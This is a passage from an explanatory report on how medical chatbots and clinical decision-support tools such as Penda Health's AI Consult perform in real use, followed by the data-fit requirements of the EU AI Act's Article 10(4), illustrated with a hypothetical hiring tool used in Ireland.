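Participants who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which would mean that nearly half of the control group succeeded if about a third of the chatbot users did.

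The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than the participants, who named 1.33 on average. But the same rule applied to the control group, so it doesn't explain why people did better without a chatbot.

The models' advice was also part of the problem. Given the whole scenario, they chose the right action in only 56.3% of cases on average, so many people would have received the wrong advice even with perfect communication.

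### Where the conversations broke down

The table shows that the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time in conversations with participants, compared with 95% when they were given the scenario directly. Even when the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, about half or more of the participants did not name one in their answer.

To investigate the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's opening message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A doctor would normally ask for the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

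The models also made mistakes. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. When one added that the headache had started suddenly, the model told her to seek emergency care, but it told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss probably arose because the chatbots gave people several possibilities and left them to choose. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

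The participants were paid volunteers with imaginary illnesses. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which a search engine works well. A chatbot might have a greater advantage with rare ones.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often support claims about medical chatbots with exam results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 licensing exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but these scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. An exam question supplies the relevant details and a short list of possible answers, so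 it skips both steps at which participants lost information.

Simulated patients did not behave like real people, though they seem closer to real use. The team gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

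The simulations also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. If GPT-4o's simulated patients chose the right action 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real participants did so only about 3 points more often. There was no relationship between simulated and real performance at naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but a developer could not safely use the simulation in place of people.

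### A second opinion at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers treat most patients. These officers have three years of training and a one-year internship, and they often have no specialist to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes for mistakes during the visit.

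In 2019 and 2020, Penda added software reminders based on fixed rules. Within a year, the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, partly because of other improvements. But the rules covered only some common conditions. In 2024 Penda introduced a first version of AI Consult, which gave feedback when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice.

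When an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another field, the second version automatically sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, but the officer still makes every decision. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can ignore, and red appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

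Much of the work went into deciding when the check should interrupt the officer. Penda first tried running it as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. In another early version, closing one red alert triggered a new check on a half-written note, which produced another red alert. Officers also waited for warnings that never came, until Penda added a green tick to show that the check was complete.

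The threshold for a red alert also had to suit the clinics. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always justified a red alert, but missing details of the patient's history did not always do so, because officers at Penda could not have recorded everything the model would otherwise have required without changing how they worked. Penda set these thresholds by writing instructions and examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each record. The prompt also summarised Kenyan guidelines, described the local pattern of disease, and included an instruction not to recommend tests that the clinics could not do.

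As in the Thai eye clinics, some delays appeared only once staff used the system with patients. Penda's team watched officers at every clinic and found that answers arrived too late to be useful, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to models that reason for longer before answering, because officers needed answers quickly.

### Errors before and after coaching

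Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the officers in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The study covered 106 officers and, by its own count, 39,849 visits (the two groups add up to 39,579). Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The published results give the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, from which we can work out approximate error rates:

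rate without the tool = (1 / visits per error avoided) / relative reduction

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 13.9 |

These are useful improvements, although the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. The raters saw only the notes, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement in history-taking may be due to officers recording more of their questions rather than asking more. Two doctors who rated the same visit also often disagreed on whether it contained an error (agreement scores of 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect).

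The table covers March and April, after Penda had begun coaching. In February, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as officers without it, whose notes the software checked for comparison without showing them the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to demonstrate the tool, told each officer how they ranked, and gave extra help to those who ignored alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

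The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in February to 12.7% in the coached period, with the same underlying model. This suggests that Penda's coaching and improvements to the tool mattered, but the margins of error overlap, and the reduction in testing errors shrank slightly. Penda improved the tool's speed and prompt during February, and no group used the finished tool without coaching, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of those improvements.

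Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, which fewer than 40% of patients answered, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Early in the rollout, when officers could not reliably see red alerts, an infant in the AI Consult group died after the model had recommended oxygen in several of them. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

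Penda and OpenAI ran this study together. OpenAI paid for it, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes, so a trial with separate funding was important.

### The second Penda trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published that trial in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. The trial was not wholly independent, because two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice.

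The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a patient returning with the same symptoms or a serious diagnosis being missed. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of the others.

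The trial was large enough to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

Kenyan family doctors again preferred the notes written with the tool. The odds that they considered the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the specific treatments that the trial examined changed little. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and started treatment for high blood pressure about equally often. Spending on antibiotics did fall by 15 cents a patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost.

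The timing may have hidden some of the tool's benefit. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so unless the officers stayed in their old groups, some in the control group had just spent weeks learning from the tool. The researchers also added no incentives to use it. In 1,000 cases with red alerts, reviewers considered 92% of the advice completely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases.

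Advice from the earlier, click-to-ask version seems to have been less safe. Penda's own staff had reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu and colleagues report that a panel of doctors found harmful advice in 7.8% of 1,469 records from 2024. At that rate, fewer than one in 3,000 random samples of 100 cases would contain no harmful advice, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

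### What separates the two results

GPT-4o did not help the British participants, but it helped Kenyan clinicians write better notes. A model's medical knowledge is therefore not enough to predict whether it will be useful. The two studies differed in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains the results.

| | Oxford | Penda |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Members of the public | Trained clinicians |
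| Task | An invented illness | Real patients |
| What the model read | Whatever the user typed | The clinician's notes and test results |
| When it gave advice | When the user asked | Whenever the clinician finished a field |
| Compared with | Search engines and people's own knowledge | Clinicians without the tool |
| Measure of success | Agreement with doctors' answers | Doctors' ratings of the notes |

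Training is one possible explanation. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. But the students worked from prepared cases, so they did not have to find out the symptoms. Training also doesn't guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

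A fairer test of design would keep the users and the model the same and change only how the conversation works. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, came close to this. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot with different instructions. One version let the user lead. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was 27.6% higher on average. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's first five suggestions included the diagnosis a clinician had given the user.

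This is good evidence that a change in instructions can reduce the first loss in the Oxford study, which came from missing information. It doesn't address the second, because the researchers measured only whether the chatbot's list was right. A person given five possible diagnoses could still misunderstand them, pick the wrong one, or choose the wrong action.

The result also gives some support to defenders of general models. Asking when a headache began is as useful in Nairobi as in Oxford, so a developer could build that habit into a chatbot once, for everyone. Knowing which tests a clinic can perform requires local information, but Penda could add this with a few paragraphs in the prompt, followed by months of work on alerts and coaching, without training a model or collecting local examples.

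### Newer models

The second Penda trial also used GPT-4o, which was several generations old by late 2026. No published trial appears to have repeated either experiment with current models, so it is unknown whether better models have narrowed the gap between the model alone and the model in use. The Google study doesn't resolve this because its user-led version also ran on an old model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

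The newer evidence mostly comes from tests without real patients. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), junior doctors and language models questioned the same simulated patients in 60 difficult cases. The doctors asked fewer questions but reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the models. One model stopped after five turns and was right in only 25% of cases. This suggests that some models still question patients poorly, but the Oxford results are a reason not to rely on simulated patients.

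Products made for health questions can also give bad advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and researchers tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that in more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended an appointment within a day or two instead of the emergency department. In borderline cases, it was also more likely to change its advice, usually to something less urgent, if a friend or relative in the description played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failure rates depend partly on the format of the test questions. If so, the rate among real users could be higher or lower.

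Small-scale trials with patients have begun. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six conversations. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot's histories were better than those from a nurse or a paper form.

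Penda could test a newer model more easily than most organisations. Its software works with any language model and can run one on live records without showing its alerts, as it did for the officers without the tool. Doctors could then compare the new model's alerts with GPT-4o's, but Penda would still have to show the alerts to officers to find out whether they would follow them.

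## The European Union's rule that data must fit the place of use

Google, Penda Health and the city of Amsterdam each decided how closely to study the place where their software would run. The European Union has made part of that study a legal duty. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk, and its strictest rules for permitted systems cover those it classes as "high-risk". These include some medical devices, as well as software that helps to hire people or decide who receives welfare. Software that only confirms a person's identity from their voice isn't classed as high-risk, so these rules wouldn't cover a bank's voice check even if it rejected speakers with some accents more often than others.

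### The wording of the rule

The provider is the company that develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name. Article 10(4) requires the provider's data sets to "take into account, to the extent required by the intended purpose", the particular features of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will be used. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives this wording as it stood after amendments in July 2026. The rule covers training and test data, or only test data if the system doesn't learn from examples.

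According to a summary on the same page, which isn't legally binding, the data must "reflect" the setting. The law itself requires less. A provider that studied the setting and concluded that its foreign data were good enough could argue that it had taken the setting into account.

Other paragraphs of Article 10 also require the data to be "sufficiently representative" and the provider to look for biases and gaps and state what it assumes the data measure. Stating these assumptions matters because even local data can have a label that measures the wrong thing, as with the software that predicted patients' spending instead of illness.

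Providers who do more than the minimum benefit from Article 42(1). According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, the law presumes that a system complies with Article 10(4) if its provider trained and tested it on data "reflecting" the setting where it will be used. The law doesn't also presume that the system is accurate or treats people equally. Li and colleagues found with the Princeville recordings that training on data that includes local speech can still make a model worse at transcribing it.

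The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has a smaller duty. Under the 2024 wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, but only as far as it controls them. Input data are what the system receives in use, such as a nurse's photographs. If the Thai eye clinics had been in Europe, this rule might have made them responsible for pictures taken under bright lights, even though many had no dark room.

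### A postponed deadline and unfinished standards

Providers do not have to comply with Article 10(4) yet. The rules for hiring, welfare and similar uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments dated 8 July, postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 10(4), but it widened the rules on using sensitive data to check for bias and moved them into a new Article 4a.

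One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which are meant to turn phrases like "sufficiently representative" into things an engineer can measure, weren't ready. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for them in May 2023. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft of this standard had earlier failed to win enough votes from national members, in a consultation that drew 1,288 comments.

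The two standards closest to Article 10 are still unfinished. One, prEN 18284, covers how to measure whether a data set is representative, relevant, complete and correct. The other, prEN 18283, covers bias that comes from data or from design choices. In February the committee hoped to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June, but a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed them as under development in July. The German standards institute's page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows a draft of the bias standard dated November 2026, so that one has probably reached public consultation. A finished standard gives providers a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Spain's AI agency, AESIA,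 refers companies to the same two drafts in its *Data and data governance guideline*.

The bias standard may also be narrow. According to ETUC, it covers bias that the provider and deployer don't intend, judged against their own specification. Amsterdam's benefit recipients objected to the specification itself, so this standard would have helped them little. The standard's description also doesn't mention bias that arises in use, whereas a proposed international document for healthcare organisations refers to "deployment-related bias".

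Outsiders can't easily influence these choices, because the drafting is confidential. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November.

### An American hiring tool in Ireland

Suppose an American company has trained a hiring tool on 10,000 hours of job interviews with Americans. The tool transcribes an applicant's recorded answers and scores them. A hotel chain in Ireland wants to buy it, and its applicants include Irish, Polish and Brazilian people. The tool may mistranscribe some of them more often, because speech recognisers make more errors with some accents, including Irish English.

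The company's obligations depend on the tool's "intended purpose". Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, an unofficial copy of the 2024 text, includes the definition, which covers the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, technical documents and sales materials. If the provider offers the tool to Irish hotels in a brochure, Ireland is part of the intended purpose even if the manual doesn't mention it.

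Article 10 doesn't explain its four adjectives. The table gives one plausible reading, with evidence that each side could offer.

| Setting | At the hotels | Evidence from the provider | Evidence from the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographical | Irish, Polish and Brazilian accents | Recordings of these accents in training and testing, with error rates for each | It uses the tool only in countries that the instructions cover |
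| Contextual | Applicants record answers at home on their phones | Tests on noisy phone recordings | It tells applicants how to record and lets them redo bad recordings |
| Behavioural | Some applicants give short or modest answers | A comparison with the ratings of experienced Irish hotel managers | Staff note when they overrule a score and report patterns |
| Functional | The score decides who gets a second interview | A test of the threshold for that decision | It doesn't use the score to set pay |

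The law sets no percentage for local data, so it is unclear whether adding 100 hours of Irish interviews, which would make up 1% of the training data, would be enough. If the company used Irish interviews only for testing, it couldn't claim the presumption, which requires local training data too. Yet the hotels would learn more from a good local test than from a small addition to the training data.

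Such a test has to be fairly large. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified Irish applicants and 30% of qualified Polish ones. With 20 qualified people in each group, we would expect two or three wrong rejections among the Irish applicants and six among the Polish ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap, the company would need about 80 qualified people in each group.

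The employer's duty is harder to interpret, because one person's interview can't be representative and a hotel can't choose who applies. The duty is most sensibly read as requiring recordings that resemble those the tool was built for. If the vendor's own website records the interviews, the hotel has very little control over them, so Article 26(4) requires little of it. The hotel must still follow the instructions, give a trained person the authority to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it has reason to think that the tool poses a risk to people's rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

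For hiring tools, the provider normally assesses its own compliance. An authority that later has doubts will have to rely largely on the provider's paperwork.

### Datasheets and development records

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known template for such paperwork. The idea comes from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its operating conditions. The creators of a data set answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, and who will distribute and maintain it. The Irish hotels could check a datasheet and learn that every speaker in the data was American.

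A general datasheet can omit details that matter for speech data, so *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Choi and colleagues, 2023) adds questions about attributes such as accent, dialect and speech impairment. The answers would help a buyer spot the kind of gap in the data that Koenecke and colleagues could only infer from the errors of commercial products.

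Both templates describe a data set once it exists. In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020) instead proposed keeping records throughout its development, as careful software engineers do. The five records are a statement of requirements, a design document, a diary of how the team carried out the design, a test report and a maintenance plan. The statement of requirements is especially useful for Article 10(4), because judging whether data fit a setting requires a description of the setting, and a datasheet describes only the data. If the requirements call for Polish speakers on phones, an inspector can check in the test report whether the data include them.

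People often leave such documents incomplete. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 "dataset cards" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. Of the 100 most downloaded data sets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about Irish accents would belong, made up 2.1% of the text.

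Filling in a form also doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks about the answers. Heger and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer questions from the datasheet template. The participants did not connect the questions with the ethical problems that had inspired them, and they wanted documentation that fitted their existing tools and was automatic where possible. Datasheets may help the people who read them more than the people who write them. In a small experiment by Karen Boyd (2021), engineers who received a datasheet with their training data were more likely to notice ethical problems in the data. None of these studies tested whether documentation leads to fairer products, and all of them examined voluntary documentation. Companies may take more care over documentation that a regulator can ask to see.

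### Models without a single purpose

Article 10(4) can be applied only if a provider specifies a use, and general-purpose models have no single use. The Act covers these models in a separate chapter, according to their capabilities. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model becomes the tool's provider and must meet Article 10(4), although it may never have seen the model's training data. The model's maker must give the company some information about those data, but a general description of sources is unlikely to show how many Polish speakers the data include. An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants may itself become the provider, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

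Article 10(3) allows a provider to meet its requirements with a combination of data sets, so the toolmaker could add a local collection to whatever data the general model learned from. But other ways of fitting a model to a place do not count towards those requirements, such as the prompt, better-timed alerts and coaching that Penda used to adapt GPT-4o to its clinics. The Act's separate rules on risk management and human oversight may cover some of that work.

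Standards won't settle the matter soon. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026. The Commission instead refers companies to a code of practice, which does not give them the presumption of compliance that standards would.

### Sensitive data and cost

To find out whether the tool rejects more disabled applicants, the provider needs to know which applicants are disabled. EU privacy law restricts the use of data on health and ethnic origin. A new exception (*Art. 4a AI Act*, ai-act-law.eu) lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must protect the data, delete it afterwards and record why they needed it. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to the makers of other AI systems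 and models, but did not require them to check for bias.

Critics think the extension goes too far. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) called it problematic in a June briefing, although disabled people could benefit from better bias checks. In January, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for a clearly limited scope, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*. Under one of the safeguards, a company that relies on the exception may not pass the data to anyone else, so an outside auditor might have to design tests for the company to run, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam. Data can also come from volunteers who explicitly consent, like the speakers StammerTalk recorded, but job applicants who fear being turned down can hardly consent freely to an employer's request.

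Companies also object to the expense. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed the requirements. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. That looks low for the Irish example. If each test interview cost €50, including human ratings, testing 80 qualified people from each of three groups would cost €12,000, and another country would need a new set of interviews. A large vendor could spread this cost over many customers. A small one might restrict the tool to the United States, which would be honest but would leave Irish hotels with fewer products. Without the test, any errors would harm the applicants who were rejected.

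### The voluntary American approach

NIST, the American standards institute, starts from the setting but leaves decisions to each organisation. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and responsibilities, and it continues throughout. Work on a particular system usually begins with mapping, when a team documents the system's intended purpose, the people it may affect, and the laws and expectations of the places where it will operate. After mapping, the team measures performance under conditions similar to those of use and decides how to manage the risks.

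Mapping covers more than Article 10(4) because it concerns the whole setting, not just the data. It also leads to a decision on whether to go ahead, which addresses what Selbst and colleagues call the solutionism trap. The framework can apply to any AI system, including a bank's voice check, and in July 2024 NIST added a guide for generative AI. But NIST can't penalise a company that maps badly or not at all. As customers, the Irish hotels could still ask the American vendor for its mapping documents and refuse to buy the tool without them.
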